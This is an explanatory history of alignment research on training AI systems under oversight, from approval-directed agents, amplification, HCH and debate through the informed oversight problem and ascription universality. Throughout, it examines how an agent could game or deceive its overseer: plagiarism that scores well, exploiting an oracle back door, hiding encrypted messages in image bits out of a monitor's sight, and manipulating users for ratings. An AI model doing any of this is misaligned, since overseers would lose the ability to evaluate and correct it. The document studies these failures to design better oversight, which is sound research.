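# From informed oversight to eliciting latent knowledge, 2016 to 2021

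## Training an AI system on an overseer's judgement

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their users want. A trained system may learn facts that its trainers do not know. The problem is to find a training method that makes the system report those facts truthfully, even where nobody can check the report. Paul Christiano, an American computer scientist, described an early version in 2016, and he and two co-authors gave the problem its present name in December 2021. The problem grew out of a particular plan for training AI systems, and it is hard to see why anyone would worry about the problem unless you know the plan.

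Christiano began this work as a doctoral student at Berkeley. According to Daniel Filan, who interviewed him for the podcast AXRP, Christiano received his doctorate in learning theory in 2017, went to OpenAI, where he came to run the language model alignment team, and then moved to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. At OpenAI, he wrote about training methods with Geoffrey Irving, Dario Amodei and Buck Shlegeris. His co-authors in 2021 were Ajeya Cotra, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Mark Xu of ARC.

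### Where the score comes from

To train a machine-learning system, developers need a way to score what it does. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by the source of that score. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label an image or say whether a car is driving well. Neither works well for a task like designing a transit system, because one person cannot take in enough of the design to judge it, and evidence on how the system turned out arrives only after about ten years.

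Training an AI system on an overseer's judgement is simple when a person can judge the outputs. The agent, which is the AI system in training, proposes an action or an answer. The overseer, which is the person or system that evaluates the agent's outputs, rates the proposal, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent to make highly rated outputs more likely. Because human time is expensive, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggests training a second model to predict the ratings and using it for most of the scoring.

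An agent trained this way learns to produce what the overseer rates highly, which may differ from what is good. Christiano and his co-authors give the example of user satisfaction, which is easy to measure and usually goes along with real benefit. But an agent strongly optimized to raise it may maintain false appearances or manipulate users into giving high scores.

### Approval for each action

In his early essay *Approval directed agents*, Christiano preferred what he called approval-directed agents to goal-directed ones, which choose actions for the sake of an outcome, possibly a distant one. In his example, a human, Hugh, oversees an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. A later essay, *Abstract approval-direction*, describes this as maximising V(a), the extent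 to which the operator would, on reflection, consider action *a* good.

His reasons mostly concern the effects of mistakes. Someone who gives an agent a goal must be able to say which outcomes are good, in the extreme case across the whole future, and an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a motive to hide the error and resist correction. By contrast, if Hugh is tired and rates carelessly, Arthur only acts carelessly, and Hugh is likely to notice unless he has approved actions that conceal the problem. Approval-direction also leaves hard design choices open, because an approval-directed agent will change how it makes decisions, or accept a different overseer, if its present overseer approves.

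Arthur takes only actions that look good to both him and Hugh, so his decisions can be no better than those of the less able of the two. Christiano replied that Hugh's rating is hypothetical, and a hypothetical Hugh can have hours for each small decision, powerful computers and many assistants. He can also start with a weak agent and have it help him oversee a stronger one. The plan grew out of this last idea.

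The right rating scale also depends on what Arthur and Hugh each know. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Hugh should instead mark down risky behaviour, or penalise a collapse very heavily and excess caution only slightly. Christiano adds that Hugh will find this easier if he understands what Arthur is thinking and why, a point that became a research problem of its own in 2016.

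Christiano also left open what he thought was probably the most important question. To predict Hugh's ratings well, Arthur may need to search and plan internally, and that planning may reintroduce goals. He hoped that Hugh's approval could govern these internal steps too, but acknowledged that this was a hope about how AI systems would turn out to work.

### Amplification and distillation

Amplification makes a stronger overseer by letting a person, H, split a question among copies of a trained assistant, X. The team of H and these copies is called Amplify(H, X). Distillation trains a new assistant to give the team's answers directly. The two steps alternate.

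Christiano and his co-authors work through a comparison of two transit designs, in which one subquestion is which design will cost less. To answer it, H asks what each will cost to build, what each will cost to maintain, and how to weigh distant costs against immediate ones. With made-up figures, the copies of X might answer that design A costs 800 million to build and 10 million a year to maintain, that design B costs 600 million and 25 million, and that the city should count thirty years of maintenance without discounting it. H calculates a total of 1,100 million for A and 1,350 million for B, and answers "A". The question and its answer become one training example for X. So do other questions from the same tree, such as "What will A cost to build?", which splits into finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs from them.

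At the start, X answers at random and doesn't help H. H can still answer some easy questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then break slightly harder questions into easy ones that X can answer, and X learns to copy the results, so the range of questions it can handle grows. As X improves, H working with several copies of X stays somewhat better than X alone. The way H splits a question need not be efficient or even natural. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, X can still learn from their answers. The tree of subquestions isn't used after training, and the final X may reach its answers in a quite different way.

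Cotra (2018) explains in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* that the loop resembles the training of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. In that training, a network proposes moves, a slow search built on the network finds better ones, and the network learns to predict what the search will choose. Amplification has no external standard like the rules of Go, which determine who has won. Its standard for a good answer depends entirely on how the human splits questions and combines the results.

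Christiano had presented a loop of this kind as a full proposal in 2016, under the name ALBA. A human oversees a weak agent, copies of that agent work together to oversee a somewhat stronger one, and so on. Each agent seeks its overseer's approval.

The evidence that the loop can work comes from the 2018 paper, and it is narrow. Its experiments used five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and replaced H with a hand-written program. X learned the tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program, while ordinary training used tens of millions of examples. So the training is stable, at least on puzzles, and learning to split a problem can take far fewer examples than learning to solve it. The paper acknowledges that its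 experiments could not test whether people can split real questions this way.

The experimenters also trained X to imitate the team's answers. For many important uses, they expected instead to derive a reward from the team's judgement and train X to maximise it. Unlike an imitator, an agent that maximises reward can find answers that would never have occurred to the team, and the team then has to judge them.

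### HCH and debate

If the loop runs forever and every distillation is perfect, the result is what Christiano calls HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH*, which he posted in January 2016 and again in 2018, he imagines Hugh with a question-answering machine. The machine answers exactly as Hugh would if Hugh had the machine, so Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on.

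In the transit case, Hugh is asked about total cost and asks a second Hugh about construction. The second Hugh receives only that question, and asks a third what comparable tunnels have cost per kilometre. The third can look this up, so he answers without consulting anyone, and the answers are passed back up the chain. The recursion ends because each question is smaller than the one above it. If the first Hugh passed his question on unchanged, every copy would do the same and no one would answer it. Christiano concedes that when the chain of questions never ends, the definition fits more than one possible HCH, and some of them might be bad.

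People can only guess how much such a tree could do. A commenter asked about a version with ten levels, in which each person thinks for one day and puts ten questions to the level below, for a total of about 1.1 billion days of human thought. Christiano guessed that this tree could start with no knowledge of calculus and work out general relativity, but added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter reasonably objected that a day, which is all anyone in the tree has, is too short to become fluent in calculus.

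William Saunders (2018) writes in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* that HCH sets a bound on what the real procedure could achieve. The bound depends on how much each person in the tree may read. Saunders notes that many descriptions suggest a person with between fifteen minutes and a day and free access to the material. Christiano worried that some inputs, such as a misleading philosophical argument, could corrupt one copy and spread to the others. He therefore also considered an overseer who sees only inputs from a fixed set, small enough for others to verify that none of them does harm. He speculated that a set of 10⁸ inputs, roughly ten words of English at a time, would probably be safe. Such an overseer cannot use the tacit knowledge that a person brings to a whole page, and Saunders became more nervous about the plan.

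Debate is closely related to amplification and came from the same group at OpenAI. Two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, each trying to persuade a human judge that it has given more true and useful information than the other. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test.

### What the overseer has to know

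Christiano wanted a safe method that people would use. A method is competitive if the aligned system it produces costs little more, and performs little worse, than an unaligned one. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) assesses training competitiveness and performance competitiveness separately, and a method can have one without the other. Cotra thinks it reasonable to expect that a distilled agent will cost no more to run than any other trained model, but she leaves the cost of training open. As Saunders summarises it, the plan is meant to produce an agent as capable as some known unaligned learning algorithm, but does not guarantee that the agent will never make a catastrophic mistake.

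The argument for the whole plan is an induction that starts with an overseer whose judgement is sound. If an agent trained on that judgement is aligned, a human working with copies of the agent should be a sound overseer for the next one. Cotra states that amplification and distillation must both preserve alignment. If either fails to do so in any round, the argument no longer holds for later agents.

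A round of training can go wrong even when no one involved intends harm. In the example of the two transit designs, suppose that X now trains on ratings. X has learned from thousands of ground surveys, and it recognises a pattern in the survey for design B that indicates soil too soft for a cheap tunnel. Accounting for the soil raises the estimate from 600 million to 900 million. If neither H nor the older copies of X can recognise the pattern, the lower estimate looks at least as good to them, perhaps better because it agrees with comparable projects, so the overseer rewards it. Nothing in X's training favours honest use of what it knows about the soil. In the next round H relies on copies of this X, so the error passes into the judgement that trains its successor.

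Amplification is meant to make the overseer stronger than the old assistant, but the new assistant may still have learned something from its data that no subquestion brings out. The overseer could reject every answer whose basis it cannot understand, but the new assistant would then lose whatever it does well for reasons the overseer does not understand, and the method would no longer be competitive. Christiano called this difficulty the informed oversight problem. His 2019 term "universality" concerns how much an overseer would have to know to avoid it.

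He and his collaborators worked on it in these texts:

- 2016: *The informed oversight problem*, by Christiano
- 2019: *Towards formalizing universality*, by Christiano
- 2019: *Informed oversight*, by Christiano
- 2019: *Universality and model-based RL*, by Christiano
- June 2020: *Inaccessible information*, by Christiano
- July 2020: *Learning the prior*, by Christiano
- January 2021: *Imitative Generalisation*, by Beth Barnes
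- May 2021: *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, by Christiano
- June 2021: *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, by Christiano
- December 2021: *Eliciting latent knowledge*, by Christiano, Cotra and Xu

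## Informed oversight as stated in 2016

Amplification should give every agent an overseer more capable than itself. In his February 2016 post *Adequate oversight*, Christiano asked whether this is enough for the overseer to reliably tell the agent's good work from bad. He set aside the more common worry, that an agent will outwit a less capable overseer, because ALBA, his proposal for a chain of agents that oversee one another, was an attempt to avoid that situation. He thought that a problem remained even when the overseer was more capable, and he described it formally in March 2016 in *The informed oversight problem*.

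### An overseer with every advantage

An agent A receives an input x and produces an output y. An overseer B gives the pair a score, B(x, y), which A learns to maximise. The people training A want a high value of U(x, y), the true quality of the output. They can't write U down or compute it directly, so they have to use B's score as an estimate.

Christiano wanted A to maximise U "to the best of A's ability". This only requires A to avoid choosing an output when it has the means to determine that another would be better. A may still be mediocre, and it may make mistakes that neither it nor B could have foreseen.

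He also made favorable assumptions about B. It is aligned, which here means that it is trying to estimate U and has no aims of its own, and it is more capable and better informed than A.

Given those assumptions, there is a good argument that the scheme should work. Suppose a traveller asks how to get to an island, and A can suggest either the ferry or a long drive over a causeway. The drive is worth 0.6. The ferry is worth 1 if it is running today and 0 if it isn't, and A thinks there is a 70% chance that it is. B has seen the timetable and knows whether it is running. From A's position, B will score the ferry at 1 with probability 0.7 and at 0 otherwise, so the expected score is 0.7, which is also A's own estimate of the ferry's value. This is higher than 0.6, so A suggests the ferry, which is the right choice given what it knows. B's extra knowledge makes the score vary in ways A can't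 predict, but A still has no reason to suggest anything other than what it thinks best.

The same holds whenever B knows everything that A knows. Write E_A for an average over whatever A is unsure about. Then

E_A[B(x, y)] = E_A[U(x, y)]

for every y that A might choose. This is the law of iterated expectations: your best guess at a better-informed person's estimate is just your own estimate. An agent that maximises the left-hand side therefore maximises the right-hand side too.

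If A is the one with the better information, the equality fails. Suppose A knows that the ferry is not running, while B thinks there is a 70% chance that it is. B scores the ferry at 0.7 and the drive at 0.6, so A earns more by suggesting the ferry, even though it knows the ferry won't come. *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016) requires B's score to be an efficient estimate of U relative to A, which means that A can't predict in which direction B's estimate is wrong. Here A can predict the error exactly, because it knows that B's score for the ferry is 0.7 too high. (*Informed oversight* is an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI alignment, and Christiano reused its title in 2019.)

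### What A learns by working

Although B is assumed to be better informed than A, it may not have seen the timetable. A gains information while it produces y, and B need not have that information, however much it knew beforehand. Christiano described what A may notice in this way as "logical facts", which follow from information that both already have but which no one knows until someone does the calculation.

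Suppose, for example, that A picks two very large prime numbers, multiplies them and outputs the product. B knows all the arithmetic that A knows and may have a much faster computer, but it has to search for the factors, and if the primes are large enough it will not finish. A knows the factors because it did the multiplication, not because it observed anything about the world that B did not.

B is more capable than A, so it can carry out any calculation that A can. But that isn't enough for B to know which of an enormous number of possible calculations A actually carried out, and B can't try them all.

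Christiano's everyday example was plagiarism. A has to write an original critical analysis and can draw on a library so large that B can read only a small part of it. A can copy from a single book, but B would have to read every book to be sure that A had not copied. B may therefore reward a copied analysis, even if B is a far better critic than A and could perhaps have written a better analysis itself.

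A could also earn an undeserved score by exploiting some bias or blind spot in B. Christiano hoped that this was the same difficulty. Such a trick probably works only while B doesn't know how A chose the output. If A explained that it had picked a certain phrase because B overrates such phrases, B could presumably correct for it. So whatever lets B see the reasons behind an output should also protect B from manipulation. This hope depends heavily on B being more capable than A.

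### An oracle with a back door

Christiano also described a toy model in which one can count how much work each party does. A and B share an oracle, O, a black box that takes a string of bits and returns another string. They can learn what O returns for a given string only by sending it that string. The work a method requires is the number of queries it makes, and no other computation counts.

Let x be 20 bits long. Suppose the assignment is to find a 320-bit y such that the oracle's output on x followed by y begins with twenty zeros. A random y meets this condition about once in 2^20 attempts, so an honest search needs about 2^20 queries, or roughly a million. B can check any proposed y with a single query.

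Suppose the oracle has a back door. For any 160-bit string z, the answer y = O(zxx), where zxx is z followed by two copies of x, always passes the test. Under U, a y of this form is bad, much as a copied essay is bad however well it reads. A can cheat by picking any z and making one query. B then runs its natural test, finds the twenty zeros and gives y full marks.

B may know all about the back door and still be unable to tell whether A used it. B would have to find the z that A picked from 2^160 candidates, about 1.5 × 10^48. Even if B can make about 10^12 queries, the square of the number an honest search needs, it will check fewer than one candidate in 10^36. An honest A has no short way to prove its honesty either, because a good y is one for which no z exists, and finding y by searching doesn't give A a short proof of that.

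If A can make only a thousand queries per assignment, an honest search will succeed about once in a thousand assignments, while the cheat succeeds every time. Any training method that reinforces high scores will therefore favour the cheat. If B refuses to reward any y that passes the test, a successful honest search also gets no reward.

Changing the assignment can fix this particular case. If B asks for the first y in numerical order that passes, B can check the answer by repeating the whole search in about a million queries, and a y from the back door will almost never be the first. But B has then told A exactly how to do the job, and an agent limited to B's own methods would be unlikely to be competitive at writing an essay or designing a transit system.

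### Paying A to explain itself

If the trouble is that A knows something that B doesn't, perhaps A can just tell B. Christiano considered training A to produce a report along with its output, and to maximise

B + λ·Info.

B is the overseer's score after reading the report, Info measures how much the report helped the overseer evaluate the output, and λ sets the weight on Info. The hope is that A will do good work and disclose whatever bears on its quality.

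Invented scores for the plagiarism case show why this fails. B scores original work at 0.6. It scores derivative work at 0.9 if A hides the sources, because the copied author wrote better than A can, and at 0.3 if A discloses them. Disclosing the sources gives an Info of 1, and original work has no sources to disclose.

| What A does | B's score | Info | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original work | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
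| Derivative work, sources hidden | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Derivative work, sources disclosed | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 + λ |

A never chooses original work, because that earns a total of 0.6 and copying silently earns 0.9 whatever λ is. A copies and keeps quiet if λ is below 0.6, and copies and confesses if λ is above 0.6. A large λ therefore creates a rather perverse incentive, since A benefits from having something to confess.

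This depends on the original work having nothing to report. Suppose instead that a report on original work earns Info of i. Original work then beats silent copying if λi is more than 0.3, and it beats confessed copying if λ(1 − i) is less than 0.3. Both can be true only if i is greater than one half. If i is 0.75, for example, any λ between 0.4 and 1.2 works. So the scheme can work when an innocent report is nearly as informative as a confession. That seems unlikely for plagiarism, because the title of the copied book lets B confirm the copying at once, whereas "I copied from nothing" gives B very little to check.

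Giving the two jobs to separate systems would remove the conflict, because a system that only writes reports is not penalized when B's score falls. But that system did not produce the output, so it would have to find out what A had detected, and would probably need to read A's internal workings to do so.

Christiano's other ideas about transparency also depend on access of that kind. Some neural networks have an attention mechanism, which selects which parts of the available material to draw on. If A used one to look at a particular painting while making its own, the trainers can tell B which painting it was. This doesn't help if A memorised the painting in training, because the copy is then spread through A's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and A doesn't need to look at the original. More ambitiously, B could see all of A's thought processes and so have all the information A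 has. jessicat objects that B would then need to understand something of A's mental architecture, and would prefer a solution that assumes less.

### Other ways of training A

Christiano thought the problem might be unavoidable. He examined two ways to train A without scoring its outputs, which might avoid the problem.

One approach is imitation, in which B does the task many times and A learns to produce similar work. B would never plagiarise, so an A that truly resembled B wouldn't either. The difficulty is measuring the resemblance. Christiano thought the most plausible existing method was the generative adversarial network, in which a second model, the discriminator, learns to tell B's work from A's while A learns to fool it. If A copies a picture, the discriminator has to detect the copying, and it is no better placed to do so than B was. It may be worse placed, because B could in principle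 inspect A's internal state, but giving the discriminator that access would reveal whose work it is judging.

The other method is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from B's behaviour what B seems to be trying to achieve and then trains A on the result. If the inferred function scores A's behaviour, it simply replaces B as overseer and has no more information than B had about how A arrived at its output. Christiano thought that inferring a function that scores whole states of the world, including whether the picture in that world is a copy, might avoid this difficulty. But this seems to need an agent that plans with an explicit model of the world, and he was unsure whether the most effective learning systems would be built that way.

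So the alternatives mostly end up with a judge who doesn't know something that A knows. This doesn't prove that every method does, and the second version of inverse reinforcement learning may be an exception. Christiano concluded that if nobody can produce good enough rewards in practice, it seems unlikely that anyone will be able to train robustly beneficial agents by reinforcement learning. He was still optimistic, and thought that both theory and experiment could make progress on the problem.

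### Proofs of guilt and proofs of innocence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, adopted informed oversight as one of eight topics in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda on machine learning. The problem is how to train a system to take actions that help an intelligent overseer assess it accurately. In the agenda's version of the plagiarism example, a system that writes novels might run an existing novel through a simple rewriting scheme. A text search would miss the copy, but a person comparing the two books would see it immediately.

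They also give an example in which the overseer has no chance of succeeding. A must generate pictures of cats, and B must make sure that A is not sending messages to a third system, C. A could encrypt a message with C's public key and hide it in the lowest-order bits of a picture, which should be random and affect the colours too slightly for anyone to see. B also knows the public key, but only C has the private key needed to decrypt the message, so to B it looks just like random bits. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that this case is less plausible than plagiarism, but use it because the difficulty is so clear.

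B then has to give every cat picture the same score, as jessicat points out. This failure is milder than the one in the plagiarism case, where copying scored higher than honest work, so training would teach A to copy. With equal scores, training does not teach A to hide messages, but it also does not discourage A from hiding them if A has some other reason to do so.

The Arbital entry adds an example in which the remedy is easy. A has to fill in part of a Sudoku grid in a way that is consistent with some full solution. Suppose A solves the whole puzzle but hands over only a few squares. B can solve the puzzle too, but if there are many solutions, most of B's won't match A's squares, and B can't tell whether A's squares belong to any solution. A can settle the question by handing over the rest of its grid.

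Two further cases on the same page isolate the difference. Let O be a one-way function, which is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. In the first case, a string y is good if it equals O(111x) for some x. B can't recognise such a string unaided, but A can reveal x, and B can check it. In the second, y is good if it does not equal O(111x) for any short x. An A that picks y at random has done what B wants, but has nothing to reveal that would let B check this. Christiano's oracle, with its back door, is an example of this harder case.

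A comment under Arbital's *Informed oversight* points out that A can justify its answer in the Sudoku case and the easier one-way function case, and that it is easy to reward A for doing so. In the hidden-message case and the harder one-way function case, there is no short proof that an output is good, only a proof that an output is bad. Realistic tasks will have many arguments for and against an output, so the commenter suggests asking how to elicit the arguments against it. I think this is the most useful restatement of the problem from this period, because it explains which cases a report can fix. An agent will readily report a proof that its output is good, but if the output is bad, only the agent has the evidence, and it has no incentive to reveal it.

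For the harder cases, jessicat considers rewarding A for choosing its output in a provably random way. In the cat picture example, B might supply the low-order bits itself, leaving A nowhere to hide a message. But this works only where A should behave randomly, and jessicat doubts that it extends to problems much different from the cat pictures.

Taylor and colleagues raise a related problem with Christiano's idea of a report. If a system writes a novel, its report could list the works that the novel refers to or copies from, but that list would not reveal hidden messages. They leave open what form of report would be open-ended enough to expose plagiarism, hidden messages and some third offence that nobody has thought of, and how to train a system on the mixed objective of acting well and reporting well.

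They distinguish the problem from scalable oversight, which is about how to supervise a system when human feedback is expensive. Informed oversight would remain a problem even if feedback were free, because the system may be complex and deceptive. They also review the methods then available for making machine-learning systems more transparent, such as approximating a model's behaviour near a single decision with a short list of the inputs that mattered most. They regard these methods as a good first step, but none of that work had dealt with a highly capable system that might manipulate its supervisors. In their view, researchers did not yet know what sort of guarantee to ask for.

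### Saunders's proposals

William Saunders made three proposals, and each depends on an assumption that is easier to grant in a toy model than in practice.

In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders proposes catching misconduct rarely and punishing it very heavily. He quotes Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that a punishment must become more severe as it becomes less certain. Suppose the library has 10,000 books and B compares each analysis with one book drawn at random. If A copied from a single book, B has a 1 in 10,000 chance of catching it. With a penalty of 10,000, A still gets a reward of 0.9 almost every time it copies, but the rare penalty lowers the expected reward by 1, to about −0.1. Honest work, with a reward of 0.6, is therefore better for A, and B has to read only one book per analysis.

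The same method works in theory for the oracle. B guesses a 160-bit z at random and checks whether O(zxx) equals y. The chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 2^160, so the penalty has to be about 10^48. Saunders states that this assumes A correctly models the modified rewards, which means A would have to understand the rule and believe it. An agent that learns only from the rewards it receives would never learn to avoid the cheat, because B would never guess correctly in any feasible amount of training.

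The method also requires a set of possible hints that always includes at least one that would expose the misconduct. For plagiarism, the hints are books. For misconduct in general, Saunders suggests using locations in a record of A's memory, or every string of text up to some length, reasoning that one of them must explain what A did wrong. Most of these strings would be gibberish, which B could ignore, but some might persuade B that a safe action is forbidden. Saunders concedes that this version needs more work.

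The penalty also causes trouble when A is uncertain whether its essay resembles existing work. If A can't read the whole library, it might think there is a 1% chance of an accidental resemblance. An essay on Shakespeare might resemble 50 books, and an essay on an obscure blog post only one. B is 50 times as likely to catch the Shakespeare essay, so its expected penalty is 0.5, compared with 0.01 for the blog post essay. A will write about the blog post even if an essay on Shakespeare would be worth considerably more. It will also prefer actions whose possible faults are hard to detect, which is the reverse of what B wants. If B knew how likely it was to detect each fault, it could scale the penalty to match, and both essays would have the same expected penalty. Saunders calls that assumption unrealistic and proposes using a lower bound on the probability of detection, which still deters known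 misconduct but only partly corrects A's excessive caution.

Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* (May 2017) returns to the conflict between B and Info. In its proposal, B scores each output before reading its explanation but can use all earlier explanations, and Info counts only what is new. With the same invented scores as before and λ at 1, the first copied analysis earns 0.9 from B, which has not yet learned to spot the copying, and another 1 from Info for the confession. The next time, B recognises the method and gives 0.3, and Info gives nothing for the confession because B has already heard it. Original work, at 0.6, is now the better choice. A has no reason to withhold the first confession to protect later scores, since each output is a separate episode and A maximises only the current episode's reward.

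This removes the conflict that no value of λ could remove, provided that explanations generalise. If A reveals that it copied from one book and B learns only to watch for that book, A can copy from another, and a large library has many others. B has to learn to recognise copying in general, for example from a trace of A's computation. Saunders also notes that A earns the reward for each type of explanation only once, which makes explaining harder to learn. A may therefore be able to deceive B for some time before it can explain the deception, and during that time A is not aligned and B cannot detect this.

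Saunders's remaining proposal, *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight*, describes an experiment in which an agent must alter some data to conceal a sensitive variable, such as a person's age, while changing the data as little as possible. The overseer tries to predict the variable from the altered data, and the agent gets more reward when the overseer fails. The experimenter also gives the agent the conflicting goal of hiding the variable in the data so that the agent's own network can still read it. That network amounts to a full explanation of what the agent has done, because anyone who runs it can recover the hidden information. The agent hands over a copy of the network but first chooses how much random noise to add to it, so the amount of noise measures how honest the agent is being.

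Saunders expected the agent to find an encoding that it could read easily and the overseer could not, which would reproduce the informed oversight problem on a small scale. The design gives the agent an incentive to deceive, so a positive result would show that an agent can hide information from an overseer of this kind, but would provide little evidence about whether ordinary training produces agents that try to. A reader of the *Proposal* liked it as a feasible form of steganography for neural networks, but thought that an overseer would need further advances in transparency to make much use of a copy of the network.

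### Christiano's later ranking

In *AI alignment topics*, Christiano lists research directions for possible funding, starting with informed oversight. He defines it as the question of how to train an AI both to act and to provide information that helps an overseer evaluate its actions. The list is undated, and he doesn't say that it is ranked.

He later noted that by the end of 2016 he no longer thought informed oversight was the most serious problem. In March 2017 he wrote that the largest technical uncertainty in his plan was robustness, meaning whether training can produce an agent that avoids malign behaviour in general, including on inputs unlike any in its training. A perfect overseer does not guarantee this, since it can only score the behaviour it sees. He thought there was perhaps as much as a 50% chance that the basic strategy could eventually train benign, state-of-the-art agents,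 if those agents learned to act without planning through an explicit model of the world. He thought agents that plan extensively with such a model were a likely obstacle. He had also set conceptual questions aside for the time being to build a practical implementation, and he did not restate informed oversight until 2019.

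## Ascription universality, defined in 2019

In the 2016 problem, the overseer fails because the agent has learned something the overseer does not know. In *Towards formalizing universality* (January 2019), Christiano tried to define the property that would rule this out. He wanted a question-answering system that knows everything any computation up to a certain size could be said to know, and he had HCH and debate in mind. He did not know whether a large enough team of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some reasoning works well but people fundamentally can't understand it.

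He called the property ascription universality. He admitted that the name was awkward, and he chose it partly to save better names for the better definitions he expected later.

The letters are used differently than in 2016. A is now the question-answering system, which will serve as the overseer, and C is the computation whose knowledge A has to match. C might be a trained agent, the training process that produced it, or something as small as a chess program.

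### What a computation believes

Christiano determines what the overseer, A, believes by asking it. If A answers "probably" when asked whether there are infinitely many twin primes, that counts as its belief. This method would misjudge someone who lied or spoke a different language, but it suits A because an overseer's knowledge is only useful in training if the overseer can state it.

C may lie, or may not answer questions at all, so Christiano listed other ways to ascribe beliefs to it. You can ask C encoded questions and work out what it would have to believe to answer as it does. You can also treat C as pursuing a goal and infer its beliefs from its actions. If a chess program is trying to win, you can infer from its moves which lines of play it expects to succeed and how much it thinks a pawn is worth. Or you can look at how C's output depends on the facts. If C outputs 1 for the number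 113,327, and would have output 0 had that number been composite, then C in some sense knows that 113,327 is prime. Christiano wasn't sure that anyone could make this last method precise, because it depends on what would have happened if a mathematical truth had been false. All of these methods also work on a part of C, such as a routine that arranges data in memory and so has "beliefs" about how the rest of the program will use the data.

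The methods can disagree. For example, the chess program might be trying to play like a human, in which case its moves show what it believes about humans. Christiano required A to do better than the beliefs that any reasonable method would ascribe to C, instead of trying to pick the right reading. Nobody has to carry out the methods, since they only define the standard A must meet.

He did not define "reasonable" formally, but it roughly means that the method must not do the hard work itself. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who reviewed the idea a year later, gave the example of a program that answers "yes" to everything. It says yes when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but if you credit it with knowing the theorem, you are supplying that knowledge yourself.

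Silly ascriptions do little harm, though. When a commenter asked whether a program that adds two numbers has beliefs about the rules of addition, Christiano replied that you could say so, and that you could also say it has beliefs about which operations please God. Neither ascription makes the program harder for A to beat, because C is hard to beat only where it has done work that makes its beliefs accurate.

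### Comparing two sets of beliefs

To decide whether A is better informed than C, Christiano asked whose estimates a third party would adopt. He did not require A's estimate of every quantity to be more accurate, because no one can meet that standard. Learning something true can make an estimate worse. For example, if the soil at a tunnel site is firm but the survey shows a pattern that usually indicates soft soil, someone who notices the pattern will make a worse estimate of the soil's firmness.

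Write 𝔼¹ for the overseer's expectations, 𝔼² for the expectations ascribed to the agent, and 𝔼 for those of an observer who compares the two. Each is in effect an infinite table with an estimate for every quantity. From the observer's point of view, 𝔼¹ dominates 𝔼² if

𝔼[X|Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X]|Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ. X is whatever the observer wants to estimate, such as the cost of a tunnel. Φ is a piece of information about the two tables, for example that the agent's estimate of the cost is above 800 million. The left-hand side is the observer's estimate of X after learning Φ. The right-hand side is what the observer, after learning Φ, expects the overseer's estimate to be. If the two are always equal, then nothing the observer could hear about either party's beliefs would make the observer depart from the overseer's estimate.

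As a numerical example, let X be 1 if the soil under a proposed tunnel is soft and 0 if it is firm. The observer knows of 100 comparable sites and thinks this one is equally likely to resemble any of them. The agent and the overseer can both read the pattern in the survey, and the overseer also has an old drilling record that helps to interpret it.

| Evidence at the site | Sites | Sites with soft soil | Agent's estimate | Overseer's estimate |
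|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern, and the drill hit clay | 20 | 18 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Pattern, and the drill hit rock | 20 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| No pattern | 60 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The observer starts with an estimate of 0.3, because 30 of the 100 sites have soft soil. Suppose the observer learns that the overseer's estimate is 0.9 and the agent's is 0.6. Only the top row matches both estimates, and 18 of its 20 sites are soft, so the observer's estimate becomes 0.9, the same as the overseer's.

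Φ can also be vaguer. If the observer learns only that the agent's estimate is above one half, 40 sites remain, 24 of them soft, so the left-hand side is 0.6. The overseer's estimate is 0.9 at half of these sites and 0.3 at the other half, so the right-hand side is also 0.6. The two sides are equal for anything else the observer could learn about these two columns, because the overseer's estimate in each row equals the share of soft sites in that row.

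Now suppose that the overseer has no drilling record and can't read the pattern either, so its estimate is 0.3 at every site. If the observer learns nothing about the agent, both sides of the equation are 0.3 and the overseer looks perfectly reliable. But if the observer learns that the agent's estimate is above one half, the left-hand side rises to 0.6 while the right-hand side stays at 0.3. The agent knows something that the overseer doesn't, and the observer would do better to listen to the agent. An overseer can be right on average and still fail this way, which is why Christiano required the equation to hold for every Φ.

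He called a property "nice" if, roughly, it is simple to define and open in the product topology. A property is open in this sense if, whenever it holds, you can confirm it from finitely many entries in the tables, each known to some finite precision.

Christiano expected trouble when X depends on the estimates of it. If X is 1 when the overseer's estimate of X is below one half and 0 otherwise, every estimate is wrong by at least one half. If X is instead one minus the overseer's estimate, an estimate of one half is exactly right. This second X varies continuously with the estimate, whereas the first jumps from 1 to 0 at one half. Christiano thought continuity was the minimum condition for avoiding such paradoxes. He was not certain that his equation was exactly the right one.

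The observer also considers how each party arrived at its beliefs. One program might calculate a figure while another contains the same figure as a guess, and the observer may trust only the first. Shah's example uses an unsolved problem in computer science, whether P = NP. If one tiny program asserts that P = NP and another asserts that P ≠ NP, one of them must be right. A doesn't have to match the correct program, because nobody has any reason to believe it.

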